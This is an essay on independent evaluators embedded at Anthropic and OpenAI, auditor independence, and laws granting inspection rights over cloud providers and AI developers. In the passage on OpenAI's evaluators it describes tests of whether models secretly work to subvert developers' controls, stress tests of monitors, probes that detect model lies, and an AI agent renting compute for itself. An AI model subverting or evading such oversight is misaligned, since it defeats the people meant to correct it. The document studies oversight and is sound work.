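On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, had started work inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture are off limits.

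Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's embedded team as they would with a colleague. Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR may also work for competitors, but says it will generally try to share even this when the stakes justify it. METR's other staff, including those working with Anthropic on separate projects, cannot see the embedded team's work.

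Anthropic cannot veto an adverse conclusion from METR. Anthropic can only require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that it considers a redaction excessive, without revealing what was removed. However, METR has no power to make Anthropic act on a bad finding.

Anthropic's other two evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. SecureBio needs approval to publish, although Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. Anthropic also plans an intermediate kind of access that would let evaluators publish without approval but show them less than METR sees.

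The third evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. It evaluates models, runs adversarial tests (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and checks whether models act as intended. Anthropic says it reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports, presumably including Faculty's.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, while it has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group, announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Financial independence is also one of Anthropic's four requirements for evaluators, and Accenture will have trouble meeting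 it. If Faculty found something serious, it would need its client's approval to publish it, and Accenture could lose other business by insisting on publication.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an agency that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish its findings.

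Redactions limited a separate METR review that began before the September pledges. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* says that METR used about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. Redactions kept it from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that the company had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to speed up too, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

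His second reason is fair, because a monitor worried about the speed of AI development should not want to publish instructions for increasing it. But this means readers must take METR's word for the conclusion. The report was also a gentle test of Anthropic's openness, because it came two weeks before the company's share sale, when investors may be glad to learn that its products are improving twice as fast.

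A month later Anthropic delayed its next large training run until at least January 2027, according to a headline in EconoTimes. The timing alone does not show that METR's findings influenced the decision.

### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, the same week that California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the evaluators' tasks, which appear here beside Anthropic's arrangements.

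| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No approval needed, narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Model behaviour, including under adversarial testing | Anthropic probably has to approve |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Two reports, after redactions |
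| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring | After redactions |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | After redactions |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's staff, with some public findings |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from a score. METR can set its own priorities within the run that OpenAI has selected, and it can look at intermediate versions of the model, records of its attempts and logs from OpenAI's monitors. When OpenAI announced the second METR assessment, a stress test of the monitors, the agreement for it was only preliminary.

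Apollo Research has described its terms in the most detail, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It says six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI supplies the tools and computing power for these tests.

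OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, but not merely because it would look bad. It can also require Apollo to redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may then explain how the redaction affects the conclusion. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

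So an employee can point Apollo to a problem, but the employee's account cannot serve as public evidence of it. If Apollo finds the same problem in the training records, it can report the finding as its own. If the problem left no record, as when a manager told someone to ignore a warning, readers may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

These terms fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to freely. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

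OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who runs this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The phrase "employee-like" is vague, and METR cannot see everything at Anthropic either, but few employees have to tell management before talking to a colleague.

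OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He is still pleased with the choice of evaluators and that OpenAI let them in without being forced to, although he thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

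The disagreement has since grown. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI narrowed Apollo's assignment to what Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, called "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's announcement had promised access to selected public and unreleased models, so this would be a reduction. The outlet is small and does not say where it got the quote. Transluce also said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

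### The conditions Apollo wants

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published nearly seven weeks before Apollo announced the pilot, warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions about AI development. Apollo proposes that the developer state specific safety claims and that the evaluator try to verify or disprove them and report publicly on the results. It borrows much of this approach from auditing in other high-risk industries and calls it a minimal starting point.

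The OpenAI pilot includes the claim that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. One confirmed attempt would disprove this, but finding none would support it only as far as Apollo had been able to look. If Apollo can examine only one part of one model's training, finding no attempts there provides almost no evidence for a claim about all internal use. Apollo's right to describe the limits of its examination, which it considered essential, therefore matters as much as its right to publish results.

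None of the reported terms requires OpenAI or Anthropic to delay a release or stop a training run after an adverse finding. The evaluators can raise $S$, the company's loss from continuing, by publishing, but the company still decides whether to stop.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR in the Hugging Face investigation.

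Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it fired him over the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details or written explanation. He objected that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking trade secrets, which he denies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

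OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says that the breach went beyond what their letter described and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It does not say what else the breach involved.

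Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but METR was among the four evaluators announced in November. The uncertainty may matter more to the remaining staff than the reason for the dismissals. An employee who does not know which conversation with METR led to Korbak's dismissal may avoid such conversations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, expects people to speak less freely whatever the truth is.

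### Access, queries and computing

Being inside the building does not help an evaluator that cannot run enough tests. Suppose that a model tries to deceive its user in one run out of 1,000. The chance that an evaluator sees at least one case in $n$ independent runs is

$$1 - 0.999^n$$

If a model shows a behavior in one of every 1,000 runs on average, an evaluator has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once in 100 runs and about a 95% chance in 3,000 runs. A company that supplies the computing can therefore limit what an evaluator finds by restricting the number of runs, even if it hides no documents.

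Goyal and colleagues studied how far computing power and data can make up for limited access to a model. They simulated auditors with small neural networks, called probes, each trained to answer one audit question about a target model. They varied how much of the target model the probe could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was, which represented the auditor's computing power. Access ranged from the model's answers alone, to the probabilities it assigns to them, to its hidden layers, which perform the calculations between question and answer.

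They trained probes for many combinations of these resources and kept the best score for each. Combinations with equal scores form a curve. If one combination on the curve has little access but many queries, and another has deep access but few queries, an auditor could accept either.

The three audits gave different results:

| Audit question | Models tested | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| How differently does a classifier treat two groups on average? | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
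| Did the developer swap a model's real answer for its answer to another input? | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to hidden layers, particularly early ones |
| Is a language model's reply a lie? | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | One hidden layer, with modest gains from queries and probe size |

More access did not always improve the lie detectors on kinds of lies absent from their training, but a larger probe still did.

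So a company that refuses to open its model could offer more queries and computing instead. This might be a fair substitute in a discrimination audit, but it would be a poor one for an auditor who suspects the company of doctoring the answers, which is when the company has the most reason to offer it. Apollo's questions about deception are closer to the two audits in which access mattered.

The study is only a rough guide to real audits because most of the target models were tiny, the researchers knew the right answers in advance, and a better probe might do more with the same resources. The experiments also did not include reading documents or questioning staff, which six people inside Anthropic can do.

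An offer of computing also doesn't settle who controls that computing. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). They separated authority over a test's design from authority over the computing, data, money and model access needed to run it. Evaluators who controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. In one exercise, Kenya's institute built new tests for fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it running the models.

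Adan and colleagues count a foundation grant as under the evaluator's control, but count a provider's credits as only partly so, since the provider can withdraw them. By that standard, METR's position is mixed. It is funded by donations and takes no pay from AI companies, but they give it access and free use of their models, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. In its work at OpenAI, Apollo depends on OpenAI for both computing and access. Like a deployer tied to one cloud, it has only one supplier, because nobody else can provide OpenAI's unreleased models.

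### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how thoroughly an outside body has checked a company. At AAL-1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about particular systems. AAL-2 requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company's risks as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

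Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models, and recommend that the leading developers reach AAL-2 soon. METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2, because it covers incidents and company practices as well as models. Apollo's pilot also uses non-public information, but covers a much narrower subject. Both placements are inferences, since neither company claims a level.

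The paper also proposes that audit conclusions expire when the facts behind them change, which can happen within days. The report on a four-month pilot may describe a model that OpenAI has already replaced. It proposes standard terms of engagement too, so that a company cannot look for an auditor who will go easy on it. A company can do that only if several evaluators can do the same work. METR, which both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted, may have won better terms partly because few organisations can do its work. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would benefit if audits became standard practice.

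### Would a common pool of money help?

Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to make auditors depend less on the companies they audit. The best evidence that this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay their own private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

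Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform on 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants, assigned their auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

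Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the reform were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The same audit firm could report more truthfully in the reformed group than in the ordinary one, so the difference came from the arrangement and not just from which firms were honest. Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

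This is strong evidence against letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, and it applies most directly to Accenture's work for Anthropic. It does not show that pooled pay alone would be enough, because the researchers introduced random assignment, pooled pay and repeat measurements together.

METR takes no fee, and its main problem is that it could lose its access. A pool that only replaced fees would change little for it, but one that bought computing for all evaluators would remove part of their dependence. Random assignment would matter more, because OpenAI could no longer drop an evaluator whose last report it disliked. With so few qualified evaluators and developers, however, the same ones would keep being paired, and an evaluator new to a company would spend part of a four-month assignment learning its systems.

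Repeat checks would be difficult too. A technician can put a probe into the same chimney a week later, but a second evaluator re-checking METR's November estimate would need the same confidential data from Anthropic, and a company worried about leaks will not want to share it twice. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that inspects the auditors of listed companies. It could re-check such estimates if the law gave it access.

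The Gujarat plants also had reason to fear a truthful report, because the regulator that received it could order a plant to close or have its water and electricity cut off. Evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic report to the public and to the company. A common pool would not give anyone the power to switch off a model or to make a company let in the evaluator the pool sent.

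## Which laws give monitors rights that do not depend on the supplier?

A bank supervisor can enter a bank without its permission. That right became less useful when banks moved their computing to a few cloud providers, because the records were then on the providers' machines. A mid-sized bank that wanted to inspect an Amazon data centre also had little bargaining power, since Amazon could lose the bank's business far more easily than the bank could replace Amazon.

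The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers the information technology they buy, whether or not AI runs on it. Unlike most AI laws, it gives outsiders rights over cloud providers.

### What a bank has to put in its contract

When a bank rents computing for a critical or important function, DORA requires certain terms in the contract. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, the bank, any auditor it appoints and its regulator must all have unrestricted rights to inspect the provider and copy important documents on site, and no other agreement may limit those rights. The bank must also be able to end the contract if the provider seriously breaches it or the law, or if the arrangement stops the regulator from supervising the bank properly. The provider must then keep the service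 running long enough for the bank to move.

Israel reportedly used its bargaining power in Project Nimbus to stop its cloud suppliers from suspending its service. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) gives weak customers terms they could not have negotiated themselves. A provider that dislikes the audit clause can't turn to a more accommodating EU bank, because every bank in the EU must ask for the same clause.

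For a monitor who suspects the bank, the regulator's right is more useful than the bank's own audit rights, because it covers the bank's records on the provider's machines even if the bank and the provider both object. A bank that uses an AI model to turn down borrowers unfairly will not send auditors to Amazon to find evidence of it.

A cloud provider also serves many customers from the same buildings, so an inspector might see another customer's data. DORA allows the parties to agree on other forms of assurance where that is a risk. This exception is reasonable, but a provider could overuse it by offering a certificate whenever a bank asks for a visit.

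Auditing a large cloud is expensive and takes rare skills, and DORA mentions "a pool of auditors" as one way to do it. Suppose an audit costs 300 and each of ten banks would gain 50 from it. No bank would pay for the audit alone, but if all ten split the cost, each pays only 30. Pooling avoids the underspending problem that Bernheim and Whinston described. DORA also limits free-riding by requiring each bank to set in advance how often it will audit and in which areas. Before DORA, European banks and insurers were auditing large clouds jointly through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group.

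Every financial firm must keep a register of all its technology contracts and show it to the regulator on request. A deployer that splits a job among several providers can keep each of them from seeing the whole job, but a regulator with the register can see that all the contracts exist. The registers are confidential, so they don't directly help journalists.

### Overseers who can enter the data centre

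DORA also puts the most important providers under direct supervision by the EU's three financial agencies, which oversee banking, insurance and securities markets. On 18 November 2025 they named the first 19. They began with the data in the registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* lists substitutability among the factors they assessed. A provider that banks cannot easily replace, such as a sole supplier, is therefore more likely to come under supervision.

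| Main business | Critical providers under DORA |
|---|---|
| Cloud and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| Data-centre space | Equinix, InterXion |
| Networks | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Technology services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |

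The list leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the overseers can inspect Amazon but not Anthropic.

For each provider, one of the three agencies is the *Lead Overseer*. It can demand contracts and incident reports, summon the provider's representatives, ask for records of telephone and data traffic, and enter and seal premises. It normally gives notice but can skip this if a warning would defeat the purpose. It chooses its own questions, unlike the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI.

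If a provider refuses to hand over information or submit to an investigation, the Lead Overseer must impose a daily penalty once at least 30 days have passed. The penalty can reach 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover and can run for six months at most. For a provider with yearly turnover $T$, the maximum is therefore

$$0.01 \times \frac{T}{365} \times 182 \approx 0.005\,T$$

or about half a percent of one year's sales. A provider with something serious to hide might think that a fair price. It would also have to reckon with a second threat, because national regulators can require banks to end their contracts with a provider that opposes an inspection.

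The penalty does not apply to a provider that cooperates with the inspection and then ignores the findings. The Lead Overseer can only issue recommendations, and the provider has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't. If the explanation is poor, the Lead Overseer publishes the provider's name and the nature of the problem, unless publication would do disproportionate harm. As a last resort, national regulators can put pressure on the provider through its customers by ordering banks to suspend or end their use of the service.

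Outside the EU, the Lead Overseer may inspect only if the provider consents and the local authorities do not object. Otherwise it must rely on the documents it has. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports industry doubts about how much control the EU will have over cloud providers, although the list includes some of their European subsidiaries. The size of the penalty also depends on whose turnover counts, since half a percent of a European subsidiary's turnover is much less than half a percent of Amazon's.

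The critical providers pay fees that cover the cost of this oversight but, like the plants in Gujarat's reformed group, do not choose their inspectors. The EU's overseers have to check only how reliable and secure the services to financial firms are, so an Azure customer that runs mass surveillance on a reliable server raises no issue under DORA.

### The British version

The United Kingdom began later and gave its regulators different powers. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a *critical third party* if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then supervise it jointly. Supervision of the first four, the European or British arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, began on 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial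 regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The government expects the number of designated suppliers to stay small.

None of the nine is mainly an AI developer. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. After the July round, the committee said the government might need to designate specific AI firms as banks use more AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

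The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* (2000), in a chapter that Parliament added in 2023, lets UK regulators demand documents, order a report from an outside expert or appoint the expert themselves, and enter premises with a warrant. They can also direct a provider to do something or stop doing it, without first proving that it broke a rule. EU overseers cannot issue such directions and can only make recommendations.

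Under British law, a provider that follows a regulator's direction in good faith is immune from claims for damages if the direction's purpose is to reduce a threat to the financial system. This immunity removes most of $K$, the contract penalties that, in the earlier model, discourage a supplier from acting. A cloud provider could therefore suspend a customer's service under such a direction without owing the customer damages.

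The chapter gives the regulators no power to fine a critical third party. They can publicly censure it, or ban it from serving some or all financial firms. The FCA says in its *Critical Third Parties (Statement of Policy Relating to Disciplinary Measures) Instrument 2024* (2024) that it will act when a provider has ignored a direction or broken a rule, and when action is "appropriate and proportionate". The regulators therefore have little between censure and a ban except limits on particular services. Like DORA, the regime is about resilience and does not address what customers do with the computing.

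### The laws on AI models

Most AI law applies to developers, so an inspector using it goes to OpenAI or Google, not to the cloud provider. The European Commission has the strongest powers in force. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

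The Commission can demand a developer's documents. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give access, which may include source code. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

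Outside monitors cannot start such an evaluation themselves, but they can take evidence to others who have formal powers under the Act. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and companies that build products on a model can lodge a formal complaint against its developer. A campaign group with good evidence would probably do best to persuade one of these two. The Commission also chooses the experts, so a developer cannot reject a tester for having been too thorough in the past. METR and Apollo Research have no such guarantee when they test models at OpenAI or Anthropic.

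American states have mostly required developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's similar RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Neither law provides for outside inspections of developers.

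Two other California bills were meant to create a profession of AI inspectors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. That defence makes certification attractive to developers, but it also gives them a reason to seek the least demanding certifier. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let people report an auditor's misconduct, but it would not have obliged any developer to submit to an audit.

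The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties, would require the largest developers to retain an "independent verification organization" that holds a government licence, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors. The organisation would continuously assess whether the developer manages catastrophic risks acceptably. Developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Each violation of the act could cost up to $1 million per day. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the bill summary on BillTrack50.

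The developer would still choose its verifier from those with licences. Gujarat's auditors also needed official approval, but that did not keep them honest while the plants chose and paid them. Licensing might work better if the government were quick to withdraw licences. Assigning verifiers at random would be safer, if there were enough of them.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill after 23 July 2026, when it was introduced and referred to two House committees. In September, OpenAI endorsed the idea of mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed compulsory audits before release and a right of access for auditors, but senators had already left for the election recess without advancing a broad AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases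 Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

Supporters of mandatory audits also disagree about whether states should be able to add their own rules. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws that place new duties on developers in areas such as auditing. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), consumer, safety and civic groups asked the Senate to make federal rules a minimum that states can exceed. A single federal auditor would spare developers overlapping inspections, but if that auditor were weak, no state could send a better one.

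For now, the main nationwide commitment is the White House Accord, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. In their letter two weeks earlier, the groups had complained that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The accord may still help a monitor a little, because the Federal Trade Commission has often treated a broken public promise as deception of consumers, so a signatory that never appoints an auditor might face a complaint there.

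| Law or agreement | Whom it binds | Who inspects | Who picks the inspector | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Financial firms and 19 suppliers | EU overseers, national regulators, banks' auditors | The state, or the bank for its own audits | Up to about 0.5% of a year's turnover for refusing access, and loss of bank customers |
| UK regime | Nine suppliers | Three regulators or their experts | The regulators appoint the expert or can order a report | Censure, limits or a ban, but no fine |
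| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | The Commission or its experts | The Commission | Up to 3% of turnover, and withdrawal of the model |
| RAISE Act | Large developers | No outside auditor | Nobody | Up to $3 million per repeat violation |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | The largest developers | A licensed verifier | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | An external auditor | Presumably the company | None in law |

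The laws in the upper two rows let inspectors enter a data centre but give them no authority to ask what an AI model does to people. The laws in the other rows let inspectors examine the model but not the cloud that runs it. Neither group covers whether a particular ministry is misusing a particular model.

### Identity checks for buyers of computing

A law on compute providers could narrow that gap. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require providers to verify the identities of their large customers, as banks do. Providers would keep records, report customers that fit a government description of high risk, and refuse access to those the government had named. The duty would start above a threshold of total computing use, and providers can calculate that use from the hours they already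 bill.

Egan and Heim compare controls on rented computing with limits on chip exports. An exported chip can't be recalled, but a provider can cut off access to a rented one the same day. A government could also restrict access to dangerous amounts of computing without banning all of it. To catch customers that split their work among providers, Egan and Heim want the providers to cooperate and the government to explain how they can share information without breaking competition law. They also want providers to check that every customer is a legitimate legal entity, in case an AI agent tries to rent computing for itself.

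The scheme covers training models. Egan and Heim explicitly leave out the computing that runs finished models, although they suggest that governments might supervise it later. Storage would not have counted towards the scheme's threshold. If it had, an official would have learned that Unit 8200 was a large Azure customer, but not what was in its files.

President Biden's 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to write rules for American cloud providers, and in January 2024 the department proposed requiring them to verify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order a year later. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers that rented enough computing to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down the machines those customers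 used to train or run models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and its successor, SB 53, has neither requirement.

The surviving requirement, under the November 2026 export rule, is that data centres find out who owns their customers, mainly to keep Chinese companies out. The rule requires no equivalent check on a domestic company that rents 60,000 chips in Texas.

### Making it cheaper to leave

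The EU's Data Act, by contrast, makes it easier for customers to leave their supplier. Since September 2025, a customer has been able to leave a cloud provider with no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to help the customer move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically impossible. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for the move, including for transferring data out, though contracts can still include a penalty for ending early.

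In the earlier formula $L = M + \ell\,T$, the Data Act lowers the cost of moving, $M$, and makes it easier to prepare a second supplier in advance, which lowers the number of days without service, $T$. A deployer then loses less if its supplier cuts it off for breaking a usage condition. If $M$ falls from 5 to 2 and $T$ from 95 days to 35, with a loss of 1 per day, the deployer loses 37 instead of 100. A supplier would have to be 2.7 times as likely to act for the monitor to keep the same leverage.

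That could partly happen, because a supplier takes less blame for cutting off a customer that can move quickly. It will also expect to lose more accounts for ordinary commercial reasons, so each one is worth a little less to it. But a supplier that acted with probability 0.3 before would now have to act with probability 0.81, and nothing in the Data Act seems strong enough to cause that increase.

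The Data Act's switching rules help customers move stored files more than AI deployments. They stop the old provider from obstructing the move, but they do not require anyone to rewrite the customer's Trainium code for Nvidia's chips or find it spare capacity in a shortage. They also cover customers who choose to leave, but do not spell out what a provider owes a customer it has expelled for a breach. The Data Act therefore probably weakens a monitor's leverage least when the work depends on scarce chips, and most when it depends on stored files, such as the recordings that Unit 8200 moved out of the Netherlands.

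### Who may speak from inside

Inspection rights are of little use to a monitor who does not know where to look. At Microsoft, the decisive information came from insiders and other sources who talked to reporters, and the law protects such people unevenly.

California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers from retaliating against employees who work on serious safety risks and report a danger. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove with clear evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not reports to a newspaper or an outside evaluator.

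This matters for the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. Even if a court accepted that one of them was dismissed for what he told METR, SB 53 would be an awkward basis for his claim, because METR is neither an authority nor a manager. A warning he gave to his own managers would fit the law better. Embedded evaluators depend on conversations like his with METR, which the statute does not cover.

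SB 53 also protects only people who work for the developer, so it does not cover an engineer at a cloud provider who recognises what a customer is storing. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader. It covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It also protects a worker who goes to the press if the authorities had time to act and did nothing, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. A Microsoft employee in Amsterdam who reported illegal surveillance might be able to rely on the directive, but one in Seattle probably could not. The groups that wrote to the U.S. Senate listed federal whistleblower protection among the measures Congress had yet to deal with.

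### A critical system with one supplier

Even with these rights, officials may be afraid to act on what monitors find. If an inspector finds a serious breach at the only cloud that can run a country's payment system, an order to stop the service would hurt people who need to buy food that week.

Under British law, the Treasury may designate a supplier only if a disruption to its services could threaten financial stability. Regulators may ban that supplier from serving banks only if they are satisfied that the ban will not threaten financial stability. The risk that justified designating a sole supplier will therefore usually rule out banning it. Regulators can still ban new contracts, restrict a single service, or direct the supplier to fix the problem. But a supplier that knows it is unlikely to be banned outright will take a direction to fix something seriously only as far as it fears censure.

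DORA tries to make the threat of switching off a service credible by requiring banks to identify alternative suppliers, and to write and test exit plans for their critical services. As an invented example, suppose a breach does 5 units of harm a day and would otherwise continue for a year, for a total of 1,825. Switching off the service does the public 20 units of harm a day until a replacement is running, so it reduces total harm only if the replacement is running within about 91 days, which a tested exit plan makes more likely.

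| Order | Days until a replacement runs | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|
| No order | — | 1,825 |
| Immediate shutdown, no exit plan | 100 | 2,000 |
| Immediate shutdown, tested exit plan | 20 | 400 |
| Shutdown in 100 days, service continues until then | 100 | 500 |

A regulator that cares about the public will leave the service on unless there is a tested plan that lets it switch the service off at once. An order deferred by 100 days works nearly as well and needs no plan. The breach continues during that time, but nobody loses the service. The Pentagon phased out Claude in this way.

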